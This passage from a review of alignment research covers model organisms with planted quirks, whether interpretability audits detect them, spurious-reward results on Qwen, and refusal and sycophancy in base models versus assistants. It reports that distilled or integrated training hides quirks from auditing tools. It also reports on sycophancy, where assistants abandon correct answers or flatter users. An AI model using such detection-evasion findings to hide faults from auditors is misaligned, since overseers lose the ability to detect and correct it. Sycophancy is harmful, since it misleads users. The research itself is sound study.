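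Harsher critics expect findings from constructed models to fail for systems even moderately stronger or different. *I support the "focus on downstream tasks" pivot*, a post about which research problems make good proxies for future ones, argues that constructed models will tend to be more useful than the faults of current systems. Future systems may know when someone is testing them and may scheme against their overseers, and researchers can build those features into a model. Both sides agree that today's ordinary assistants are poor stand-ins for such systems, but they disagree about whether models with constructed faults are any closer.

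### The Model Organism Lottery

Szablewski and colleagues tested part of this question in July 2026. Interpretability tools had often found planted faults easily, and the group suspected that this was because of how researchers planted them. The group gave each of several small models one of three harmless quirks: treating false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian dishes whenever food came up, or bringing up submarines in any military discussion. The starting models were OLMo2-1B, whose training data and procedure are public, and Google's gemma-3-1b-it, each with about a billion parameters.

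The study used seven ways of planting a quirk. Three of them add a new round of training to a finished assistant:

- fine-tuning on chat transcripts that display the quirk
- fine-tuning on artificial documents, such as news articles and advertisements, that mention it indirectly
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that needs no reward model and directly raises the probability of the preferred reply over the rejected one.

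The researchers ran each of these with and without an equal amount of unrelated text, which makes six methods. For the seventh, they altered part of the data from the DPO stage of OLMo's original post-training to fit the quirk, then reran that stage. This "integrated" method comes closest to how a fault might arise by accident.

A stronger quirk is presumably easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. On held-out prompts meant to trigger the quirk, nearly all the models' rates were within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's. On unrelated prompts, the quirk appeared in only 0.14% of replies on average. The researchers also had another language model try to guess the quirk from ordinary replies, and it usually could not. They left the submarine models trained on documents out of the main results because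 the OLMo versions made the quirk too easy to guess.

They then applied four interpretability methods to all 61 models. Each works on activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Steering adds a chosen pattern to the activations, here the average difference between the altered model and the original, to see how the output changes. The logit lens shows which words the model would be most likely to produce if activations from inside the network were treated as the final ones. The Jacobian lens is a version that corrects for changes between layers. For the oracles and steering, a language model that did not know the quirk had to name it from the results.

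Versions of a quirk differed widely in how easy they were to read, even though they showed it about equally strongly, so detectability depends on more than the strength of the quirk. No ranking of training methods held across quirks and tools. The most consistent result was that the integrated models were the hardest or second hardest to read with oracles and steering. With the logit lens, the Italian-food quirk was an exception.

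The group also trained 96 models by distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's outputs. They paired OLMo teachers with Gemma students and the reverse, because models that start from the same network can pass traits to each other through hidden patterns in the text. The students showed the quirks about as often as their teachers, but the oracles identified the quirks far less often.

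| Models | Average accuracy of the activation oracles |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO models | 10.8% |
| All students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of transcript-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of DPO-trained teachers | 5.6% |

A student therefore acquires its teacher's behaviour without the same readable traces. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary planted quirks are easy to find partly because the training text is stylistically unnatural, and that a student's quirks are harder to find because it learns from a teacher's normal-sounding replies. Even if that explanation is wrong, similar behaviour in two models does not show that a tool that works on one will work on the other.

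Other choices also affected the results. With the quirk, method and strength held constant, submarine models trained on newly generated data were harder to read than those trained on existing data. Adding unrelated text, which researchers had recommended as a way to hide the traces, lowered the oracles' accuracy in two of eight OLMo comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The ranking of methods stayed fairly similar between OLMo and Gemma starting models for the Italian-food quirk, but not for the cake facts. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the large gaps. However, the group checked this only for the cake quirk.

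The strongest results generally needed access to the model from before the quirk was added. The group points out that many frontier models have no such natural reference, so the tools may perform worse on real systems than in the lab.

These results bear on the charge's third premise, that researchers extend their findings to language models in general or to future systems. Auditing tools that succeeded on one model often failed on another of about the same size, with the same quirk at about the same strength. Treating success on a planted quirk as progress towards finding real faults requires a bigger step, from either model to a much larger system with a fault that nobody planted. The interpretability researchers who had asked which network should be their field's *Drosophila* warned in 2025 that concentrating on small models or selected tasks could reward methods that fail in the settings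 that matter most for safety.

Szablewski and colleagues compare ways of training a quirk into a model, but they do not compare base models with assistants. They introduced every quirk during or after post-training. They expect that a quirk introduced earlier would be harder to detect, because it would be more entangled with everything else the model learned, but they did not test this. Their quirks were also harmless, and the models they used are probably too small for sophisticated deception. The study is good evidence against trusting a single model organism, but it does not show which kind would be better.

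### What makes a specimen realistic

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed checking each altered model for side effects before drawing conclusions from it. The model must show the planted behaviour when triggered rather than all the time, keep the general abilities of the assistant it came from, and have writing and activations that look natural on ordinary prompts. The group reviewed eleven earlier works on such models. All had measured how often the planted behaviour occurred, but only four had fully reported tests of general knowledge, and none had fully measured the quality of ordinary conversation.

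The measurements compare each altered model with its starting assistant on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means no detectable difference. For knowledge and conversation, the score is the altered model's result divided by the starting assistant's, capped at 1. For reasoning, a judge model reads worked solutions to mathematics problems and guesses which of the two models wrote each one. The score is 2(1 − *d*), also capped at 1, where *d* is the share of correct guesses. It is 1 if the judge does no better than chance and 0 if the judge is always right. For activations, the score is 1 minus the share of decoded words that relate to the planted behaviour.

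Wang and colleagues first applied these measures to 80 models from Pando, a public set of models that follow hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The models kept 85.7% of their starting assistant's conversation score but only 46.7% of its score for natural reasoning. Their makers had trained them to output a single "yes" or "no", and one produced no explanation when the researchers asked it to explain a decision. Retraining with DPO repaired much of the damage.

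They also reanalysed 19 models from the Lottery study and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Integrated training made quirks harder to find, but damage to a model's general abilities seems to make them harder for this tool to find too. An unrealistic model may therefore make a tool look worse than it is, not just better, as is usually feared. So researchers can't correct for an unrealistic model just by assuming that the true result would be worse.

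The group's own experiments also support this. They trained versions of the assistant Llama 3.1 8B to make one of three biased medical decisions: to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, or to choose low doses for Asian patients. Among the models with the racial bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more of the bias in those with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). Among those with the gender bias, it revealed less in models that were better at conversation (−0.40). Wang and colleagues do not claim that realism alone caused these differences.

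They recommend DPO over supervised fine-tuning, which reduced the models' medical accuracy more, and advise against adding general chat data without a specific reason. Adding it made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because the models picked up the style of the added text. They also recommend moving the altered model partway back towards the original by merging the two. The merged model has parameters (1 − *q*)*W*₀ + *qW*₁, where *W*₀ stands for the parameters of the starting assistant and *W*₁ for those of the altered model. In one model with the age bias, setting *q* at 0.8 left the bias about as frequent as before, but at 0.6 or below the bias became too weak to study.

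Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, treat a model organism as a sample from the class of all models that have some property *P*, such as a secret loyalty. Researchers want to learn about the whole class, including models that nobody has built yet. They deliberately choose each model organism from that class, so the way they make it can bias what they learn about the rest.

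The group tested published models with planted faults and found that almost all had become much less consistent in their preferences. Many followed instructions less well, even when their scores on a standard knowledge test had barely changed. Some also repeated their training material unprompted. Among models made by training Qwen-14B on artificial documents, 15.2% of 18,584 replies mentioned a fictional AI model or laboratory from those documents. The group examined 300 of these replies and judged 41% to be unrelated to the prompt.

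One critic replied that most of this evidence was weak and that such models are not supposed to be normal assistants. The critic saw no great problem with using them to study extreme personalities or emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour on unrelated topics. The leaks do matter when testing whether auditors can find a hidden fault. A similar distinction appears in the discussion of Francis Rhys Ward's *Three types of model organism*. A constructed organism should behave like the real case so that researchers can learn about that case. A worst-case organism only has to make a task, such as finding a hidden goal, at least as hard as it could be in reality, and it need not be realistic. The distilled students in the Lottery study might serve well as hard cases for auditors even if no real fault ever arises that way.

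Basani, Tan and Li warn in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that fine-tuning a model during an audit may erase the deception the audit is supposed to expose, making the audit appear to succeed.

Wang and colleagues also propose measuring a specimen's realism by how closely it resembles the assistant it came from. This suits research on faults in products like today's. It is less suitable for a surrogate for a future system, which might differ from current assistants in many respects besides its fault. Researchers also couldn't use these measures to choose between assistants and base models, because an ordinary base model would score badly on conversation even without a fault. To compare the two fairly, they would have to plant the same fault in one model during pretraining and in another during post-training, match its strength, and then test how well findings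 from each predict faults that nobody planted.

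## Which models alignment researchers study, and why

Chess was a standard object of study in artificial intelligence long before language models. In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod defended spending expensive computer time on correspondence games by calling chess the "drosophila of artificial intelligence". The economist Herbert Simon put the comparison into print in 1973, and it soon became common. In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, the historian Ensmenger (2011) asks how the choice of chess affected the field.

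Chess, checkers and Go all have clear rules and unambiguous results. Ensmenger attributes the success of chess in AI research largely to the culture around the game. Players had long recorded games in a notation that was easy to convert for a computer, which gave programmers a supply of openings, endings and complete matches. A rating system measured each year's progress, and tournaments brought publicity. Many programmers already played chess, and the public took skill at it as a sign of general intelligence.

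In 1950 Claude Shannon published the first article on programming a computer to play chess. He preferred programs that would follow only the promising lines of play, as strong human players do, but he described in detail a cruder method called minimax. The program lists possible moves, replies and counter-replies to a fixed depth and scores the final positions, with higher numbers for those that favour White. It then works backwards, assuming that White will choose the highest score and Black the lowest. Minimax was easy to program and played better on faster computers. After a minimax program won the first American computer chess championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned the alternatives.

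In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using minimax to examine 200 million positions a second. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence who had worked on chess programs himself, compared computer chess to what genetics would have become if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding flies for racing: "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had originally wanted programs that found good moves for the reasons a person would, but tournaments rewarded good moves regardless of how programs found them.

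Ensmenger concludes that computer chess produced little theory, and he blames the minimax search algorithm more than chess itself. Geneticists found a new use for the fruit fly when they brought wild flies into the laboratory to study populations, and he thinks chess had no equivalent. Kasparov was later more positive about chess. After the program AlphaZero learned it by playing against itself, he wrote that the game was still a "laboratory of cognition".

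The parallel with chess is loose, because chess is a task and an assistant is a kind of model. But the history of chess research shows that scores and contests around a standard object of study can distract researchers from their original question.

### From base models to assistants

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. Researchers at the time studied them as base models, because OpenAI did not introduce InstructGPT until 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of that year, and most people, including researchers, came to encounter language models as assistants. Researchers still used base models when they needed to look inside a small network, as in interpretability work on GPT-2 and Pythia.

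The best numbers on the change come from the wider field of natural language processing. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs*, Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024) searched 7,650 papers from ten major conferences between 2020 and 2023 for the names of 103 models, and grouped each model with the models built on it. One group consists of BERT, a 2018 Google model that produces representations of text rather than conversation, and its descendants. This group's share of all mentions fell from 55% at a conference in late 2020 to 25% at the same conference in 2023, while the GPT group's share rose from 5% to 30%.

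The standard language model changes within a few years, whereas a laboratory species can stay in use for a century. Zhu and Rzeszotarski measured how much the mix of models overlapped between conferences. The last two conferences in their data, held half a year apart, overlapped by 52%. Over three years, the overlap fell to between 24% and 31%. Findings about "language models" from 2020 and 2023 may therefore describe mostly different models.

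### What the counts can and cannot settle

Three recent counts bear on the charge's first premise, that most alignment research examines assistants, though none of them covers alignment research specifically.

Zhu and Rzeszotarski also measured how often a paper names one family of models more than all other models combined. Around 80% of papers did, though the share was 70.2% at the last conference. Mentions are a rough measure, since a paper can name a model repeatedly without experimenting on it. Still, the result suggests that many claims about language models rest mainly on one family, and the two researchers warn that readers may mistake that family's quirks for properties of language models in general.

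Their data contain a more direct sign of this. By late 2023, papers used general terms such as "language model" about 2.7 times as often as the subject's growing popularity would predict, but they did not name specific models any more often. Authors were making more general statements without discussing more models to support them, as we would expect if the charge's third premise were true. However, a change in writing habits could produce the same pattern.

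*Modelpedia* (2026) catalogues published findings about particular models. It draws on papers accepted in 2024 and 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, ranked by keywords in their abstracts and reviews. A language model read the top 972 papers, about 15%, and extracted 1,026 findings with supporting quotations. A second language model checked the findings and confirmed them all, with minor disagreements about the main measurement in about a fifth of the records.

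Among language models, the Llama, GPT and Mistral families had the most findings. The ranking of papers may have contributed to this, because papers scored points for naming well-known models such as Llama 3. Most findings concerned one model and one dataset. Most were also correlational, meaning that researchers measured and compared something without altering anything inside the model. Almost no findings about closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, came from interventions such as changing a model's activations and recording the effect.

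*Modelpedia* also omits much of what alignment researchers do, because it includes only findings about models that already existed. This excludes findings about models that researchers trained for their own experiments, such as the deliberately misaligned models described in the previous section.

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, examines what researchers do with models rather than which ones they choose. Miller and colleagues selected 258 highly cited papers that named one of eight open model families, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral, and whose research needed access to the weights. For comparison, they collected 137 papers that used closed models.

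| Use of open models | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% |
| Examining the model's internals | 27% |
| Compressing the model | 27% |
| Other modifications | 16% |
| Continued pretraining | 8% |
| Combining models | 8% |
| Testing hardware | 1% |

Many papers appear in more than one row. Researchers did little with closed models beyond sending prompts and reading the replies. Miller and colleagues first collected papers on GPT-4 and Claude 3, none of which involved fine-tuning a closed model. They had to look elsewhere to find eight that involved fine-tuning GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

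None of the three counts separates base models from assistants. Zhu and Rzeszotarski grouped models by descent, so GPT-3 and the assistants made from it are counted together. Miller and colleagues sorted papers by model family. *Modelpedia* does have a field for each model's exact variant, which someone could use to count base models and assistants separately. That would work only where the original papers specify the variant, and many may not. In *Modelpedia*'s published sample entry, the field reads "not specified in source".

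The roughly 130 papers on GPT-4 and Claude 3 must nearly all concern assistants, because neither developer made those base models generally available. It is safe to say, then, that assistants dominate research on closed models. For open models, researchers can often choose either the base model or the assistant, and the counts don't show which they choose more often. Recent work on planted faults also uses assistants. Szablewski and colleagues added their quirks to two small assistants or introduced them during an assistant's post-training, and Wang and colleagues started from an assistant with eight billion parameters. These examples come from one branch of alignment research, so they don't show what share of the whole field studies assistants.

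### Why researchers choose assistants

The most defensible reason to study chat-tuned models is that people use them. A researcher who wants to know whether a product gives dangerous advice has to test the product, and evidence about its base model would be irrelevant.

Assistants are also much easier to test than base models. In the sycophancy experiment described earlier, an assistant replies to the user's objection, whereas a base model may write the objection itself. The researcher has to design a prompt that keeps the base model on task, and critics can ask whether the result reflects the model or the prompt.

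Benchmarks can favor chat-tuned models by applying a chat format to every model. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave mathematics problems to two of Alibaba's base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with and without the official chat format. Both did much worse with the format because it was unfamiliar to them. Such benchmarks will therefore make base models look less able than they are, and researchers who see only those scores have one more reason to leave base models out of their studies.

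Access also affects which models researchers study. Miller and colleagues note that the most capable models tend to be closed, and that researchers who use one through its developer's website or API don't have to run it on their own hardware. The models available this way are normally assistants. If the developer withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can repeat experiments on it.

Restricted access only partly explains why researchers study chat-tuned models. Researchers who followed the matter recall that OpenAI readily gave outsiders access to GPT-4's base model, often after little more than a message asking for it. Most did not ask, because the base model was much less useful than the finished assistant. Companies were more reluctant to share "helpful-only" models, which are trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones.

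By mid-2026, outsiders found it harder to get access to any unreleased model from a leading developer, and some researchers believed that access might now require government approval. Existing arrangements are mainly for safety testing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to give evaluators adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safety measures, such as a helpful-only model. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, access to it without its usual guardrails. Such versions lack some effects of post-training, but a helpful-only model is still an assistant and cannot replace a base model in a matched comparison.

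Researchers can make that comparison when a developer publishes both versions, as Alibaba does with Qwen, Meta has done with Llama and the Allen Institute for AI does with OLMo. Pretraining data is harder to obtain. None of the open models that Miller and colleagues investigated came with it, so a researcher who finds a trait in one of those base models usually cannot trace it to the documents it came from. OLMo, which they did not investigate, is published with its pretraining data.

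### When random rewards improved Qwen

Research on mathematical reasoning shows what can happen when a field relies on one model family. By 2025, Qwen had become the usual choice for open research on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model normally receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) cites ten recent papers whose conclusions were based on experiments centred on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

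They trained the same model with rewards that carried less and less information, and tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

| Reward | A reply earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | its answer is right | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | it matches an answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
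| Random | a simulated coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding Qwen's answers at random produced almost three-quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct ones. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers did little for Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse. Shao and colleagues then tried two published training methods that had seemed to work with very little supervision. Both produced large gains on Qwen and often none on the other families. A researcher who tested only Qwen could have credited either method with an improvement that nearly any reward would have produced.

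The gain from random rewards is puzzling because of how the training works. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets an advantage

*A* = (*r* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

where *r* is its own reward. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a coin decides *r*, a good answer and a bad one both have an expected advantage of zero, so the rewards should not favour either.

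In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a safeguard that limits how far one update can change the model. With a 20% limit, a token's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.6, but from 0.01 to only 0.012. Clipping may therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reasoned by writing Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training on uninformative rewards, it wrote code in more than 90% of its answers. Llama and OLMo had no equally useful habit for clipping to strengthen.

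Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had seen the MATH-500 problems during training. When given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer set of problems, published after Qwen's release, the rate was zero for both models. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards still produced steady gains on these, but random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement. Part of the original gain also came from the chat format used in testing rather than from better mathematics. The format was unfamiliar to the base model and lowered its initial score, and training mostly brought it back to the level it could already reach without that format.

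Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the memorised answers inside the network. As training on wrong rewards continued, Qwen assigned increasing probability to the correct MATH-500 answers but became worse at predicting the text as a whole. To find which layers restored the improved accuracy, the researchers copied activations from the trained model into the original, one layer at a time. They traced the retrieval of memorised answers to layers 18 to 20. Strengthening or weakening particular neurons in those layers raised or lowered the model's score on the memorised problems. Llama and OLMo showed no comparable pattern.

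Other researchers doubt that memorisation fully explains the gains from random rewards. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model anything, and found that random rewards also improved Llama models. They suggest that a strong model benefits because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

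In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested that suggestion on OLMo 2, one of the families that had seemed unaffected. They compared two saved versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun to train it on a more selective mixture of text. Both versions learned from the same answers with the same random rewards. On newly generated arithmetic problems, the later version gained an average of 13.7 percentage points over 16 runs, and the earlier one gained 2.9. When the earlier version had written the answers, the average gains were 4.5 points for the later version and 0.6 for the earlier one. Neither the quality of the answers nor memorised test problems can therefore fully explain the effect, so something about the state of the model must matter as well.

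These results conflict less than they seem to. In one of the runs by Mao and colleagues, the later version rose from 13.5% to 80%, yet the average gain across that set of 16 was only 4.5 points. When results vary this much, a group that ran the training a few times could easily conclude that it failed, while a group that reported its best run could conclude that it worked. *Spurious Rewards* and the work on memorisation concern MATH-500, where Qwen had memorised many of the answers, while the OLMo gains were on problems whose answers no model had memorised in large numbers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models. There is good evidence that memorisation is a major cause of Qwen's gains on MATH-500, but it can't be the only way random rewards help a model.

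The OLMo result also counts against the conclusion that OLMo does not respond to random rewards. Shao and colleagues had shown that findings from Qwen did not carry over to OLMo, but drawing that conclusion from their work again generalises from particular versions and tests to a whole family.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model, which is the biggest difficulty for the case against assistants. Wu and colleagues ran the same training on the assistant version and found only marginal gains, so researchers who had used it would have been less likely to be misled. Testing other model families exposed the problem, but testing a newer Qwen might not have, since Yan and colleagues found the same signs of memorised test problems in Qwen3-8B.

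## Traits that exist before post-training

Comparisons with base models have shown that an assistant's distinctive traits often exist, at least partly, before post-training. Researchers tend to credit post-training with these traits because developers designed that phase to change behaviour. The best-studied cases are refusal, sycophancy and step-by-step reasoning.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2024) measured how much post-training changes a model's choice of tokens in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had an assistant answer 1,000 questions and checked how the base model ranked each token the assistant chose. The token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed most were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank" and "However", but they also included words of apology and refusal. These figures probably understate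 the effect of post-training, because the base model was continuing text that the assistant had begun, and one changed token near the start, such as "sorry", can turn an answer into a refusal.

### Refusal

*Base LLMs refuse too* (2024) tested three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and an assistant made from each on 100 harmful requests. The models used greedy decoding, always picking the most probable next token. A reply counted as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the assistants 90%. Both refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not just failing to cooperate.

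Refusal rates depend heavily on the prompt. One of the researchers later tested Pythia 12B, an older base model, which refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt simply labelled the user's and assistant's turns, and all of them when the prompt also began by describing a helpful, polite AI assistant. Many of these were "incompetent refusals", in which the model says that it doesn't understand or doesn't know how to help. Such sentences are common on the internet, which may be part of the reason base models refuse. A commenter suggested that base models also refuse because they predict what the character in the text would say, and an assistant is more likely to refuse than, for example, a henchman.

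The researchers also wanted to know whether base models and assistants refuse by the same internal means. They used a refusal direction, a technique from earlier work by Arditi and colleagues. One can picture a model's activations at a given point as a position in space. The refusal direction is the arrow from the average position for harmless requests to the average position for harmful ones:

*r* = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests.

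Adding a multiple of *r* to the activations should make a model refuse more. To make it refuse less, researchers remove the part of each activation *h* that lies along *r*, replacing *h* with *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*, where *u* is *r* scaled to length 1. If activations had only two numbers, removing the direction (1, 0) from the activation (3, 4) would leave (0, 4).

An assistant has the same architecture as its base model, so researchers can compute the refusal direction in one and apply it in the other. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, adding the assistant's refusal direction to the base model made it refuse more requests, including harmless ones, and removing the direction nearly eliminated the base model's refusals. Each base model therefore seemed to share a refusal mechanism with its assistant, so the researchers dropped their assumption that fine-tuning had created it.

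LLaMA 1 7B was different. Adding a direction still produced refusals, but the base model's own direction often produced incompetent refusals, and removing that direction did not stop the base model from refusing. Fine-tuning seems to have changed the mechanism more in this model. Chatbot text in newer models' training data might explain the difference, since Meta collected LLaMA 1's web text before ChatGPT's release. But LLaMA 1 was also a weaker model, and the researchers could not separate the two explanations.

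Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, transferred a refusal direction from a base model to its assistant. They tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with its own refusal direction, with one from its base model, and with one from a different assistant trained from the same base using only supervised fine-tuning.

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
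|---|---|---|
| No change made | 98% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct itself | 1% | 100% |
| The other assistant | 36% | 98% |
| The base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on this assistant, although the base model refused 21% of harmful requests. Two separately trained assistants had more in common with each other than this one had with its base model. But Du and colleagues also computed a direction that separates true statements from false ones, and the base model's version worked about as well in the assistants as the assistants' own versions.

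These findings are compatible with the 2024 results, because a base model can respond to the refusal direction of the assistant trained from it even if its own refusals work differently. Two papers from 2026 add evidence that training changes refusal. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models to refuse by three different methods, and each method produced a refusal direction different from the base model's and from those of the other methods. The training also changed which requests the models refused. Base Llama 3.1 8B refused 6% of a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, compared with 59.6% after supervised fine-tuning. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found little refusal in an OLMo base model, but a working refusal direction after supervised fine-tuning.

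Other researchers have compared activations as a whole. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few features in a dictionary of thousands, which people can often interpret. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (2024) trained SAEs on the base versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, then used them to rebuild the activations of the matching chat models. The chat models predicted text about as well as they did with SAEs trained on their own activations. The method failed for Gemma v1 2B and for unusually large activations, which make up fewer than 1% of the total.

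Good overall transfer from a base model to its chat version can hide a difference in the trait under study. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that, in Gemma, base autoencoders did about as well on general measures as ones further trained on chat data. But the base autoencoders reconstructed the refusal direction less accurately, with a cosine similarity to the original of 0.86, compared with 0.98 for the further-trained ones. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studies a more direct comparison using crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for both the base and chat models and so can track which concepts shift or emerge during fine-tuning.

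Models in several families refuse some requests before post-training, so researchers who studied only assistants would have wrongly concluded that post-training teaches these models to refuse. But post-training nearly doubled the refusal rate in the 2024 experiment, and in some models it replaced much of the mechanism behind refusal, so anyone who wants to change how an assistant refuses still has to examine the assistant.

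### Sycophancy

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported that sycophancy was already present in pretrained models. In their test, a user describes themselves, states an opinion and asks a question with two possible answers, one of which matches that opinion. They counted how often the model gave the matching answer the higher probability. Larger models did so more often, and models with no preference training did so about as often as models with it. Perez and colleagues suggested that this happens because internet text contains many conversations between people with similar views.

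The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist found this hard to believe, because nothing in the prompt tells a base model that the assistant shares the user's opinions. In *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), nostalgebraist ran Perez's questions about language research on OpenAI's models. The base models davinci and davinci-002 gave the answer that matched the user's opinion average probabilities of 53.7% and 53.5%, where 50% would be neutral. A commenter with access to GPT-4's base model reported 56.7%. The instruction-tuned models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were clearly sycophantic.

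Perez suggested that the difference between the two measures might explain the disagreement. A model that gave the matching answer a 55% probability on every question would score 55% on nostalgebraist's measure but 100% on Perez's. However, nostalgebraist repeated the analysis with Perez's measure and got very similar results. Changing the end of the prompt to match Anthropic's also made little difference. Others discussing the post wondered whether Anthropic's "pretrained" model had already learned to imitate a helpful assistant, but Perez said that it had not. The most likely remaining explanation is that the two companies' base models differed, perhaps because they were trained on different text.

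Later work found that "sycophancy" covers behaviours with different origins. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five lineages on multiple-choice questions. In some tests the prompt included a claim about the answer, such as "I think the answer is B". In others the model answered first and the user then objected.

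They also distinguished how firmly a model held its answer from how far a claim moved it. A model's lead is log *p*(own answer) − log *p*(suggested answer), and the push is how much a claim reduces that lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push at least equals the lead. Suppose a base model gives its own answer 60% and the suggested one 20%, a lead of 1.1, while the assistant trained from it gives them 96% and 1%, a lead of 4.6. A push of 2 changes the base model's answer but not the assistant's. The assistant then looks more independent, even though the claim moved both equally. This matters in practice because post-training multiplied the typical lead by between 2 and 20.

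Every base model that Yao and colleagues tested shifted its answers toward claims in the prompt, and shifted more for a professor's claim than for one from a stranger who is usually wrong. They made ten such comparisons between claims in each of five lineages on each of four datasets. The base model and its released descendant agreed on which claim had the larger effect in 196 of the 200 cases. Part of this effect is not deference, because mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of the professor's claim.

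The tendency to abandon correct answers when a user objects came mostly from post-training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models that could be tested mostly kept their correct answers. The released assistants abandoned more than half of their correct answers on the questions where they were least certain. The tendency was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training.

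Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, disagree about the claims in the prompt. They tested seven kinds of misleading cue and found that four of five base models switched to the wrong answer less than 5% as often as their assistants did. The fifth, the base version of Qwen2.5, switched more often than its assistant. These figures compare the number of switched answers, counting only questions that a model first answered correctly. A base model that did badly in the assistant's prompt format would therefore have had fewer answers that could switch, which could explain part of the gap. They also found only weak traces of the cues inside those four base models, but the clearest trace came from a user's suggested answer, the kind of cue that Yao and colleagues had used.

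*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed three model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through each stage of training. It used three tests: a version of Perez's opinion test, one of whether models abandon correct answers when a user argues back, and one of whether they flatter people who ask for personal advice. The table averages the three families' scores.

| Test | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
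|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Abandons a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Flatters or avoids challenging the user | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training, which is usually blamed, raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the flattery appeared during supervised fine-tuning. The base models' high score for abandoning correct answers seems to contradict Yao and colleagues, but the users in this test gave reasons and citations, not just an objection. A base model that treats claims in its prompt as evidence could be expected to yield to them.

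Preference training may still be partly responsible, indirectly. Yang and colleagues point out that other companies' assistants, which had themselves been through preference training, wrote much of the fine-tuning data. During supervised fine-tuning, a model could pick up sycophancy that originally came from another model's raters.

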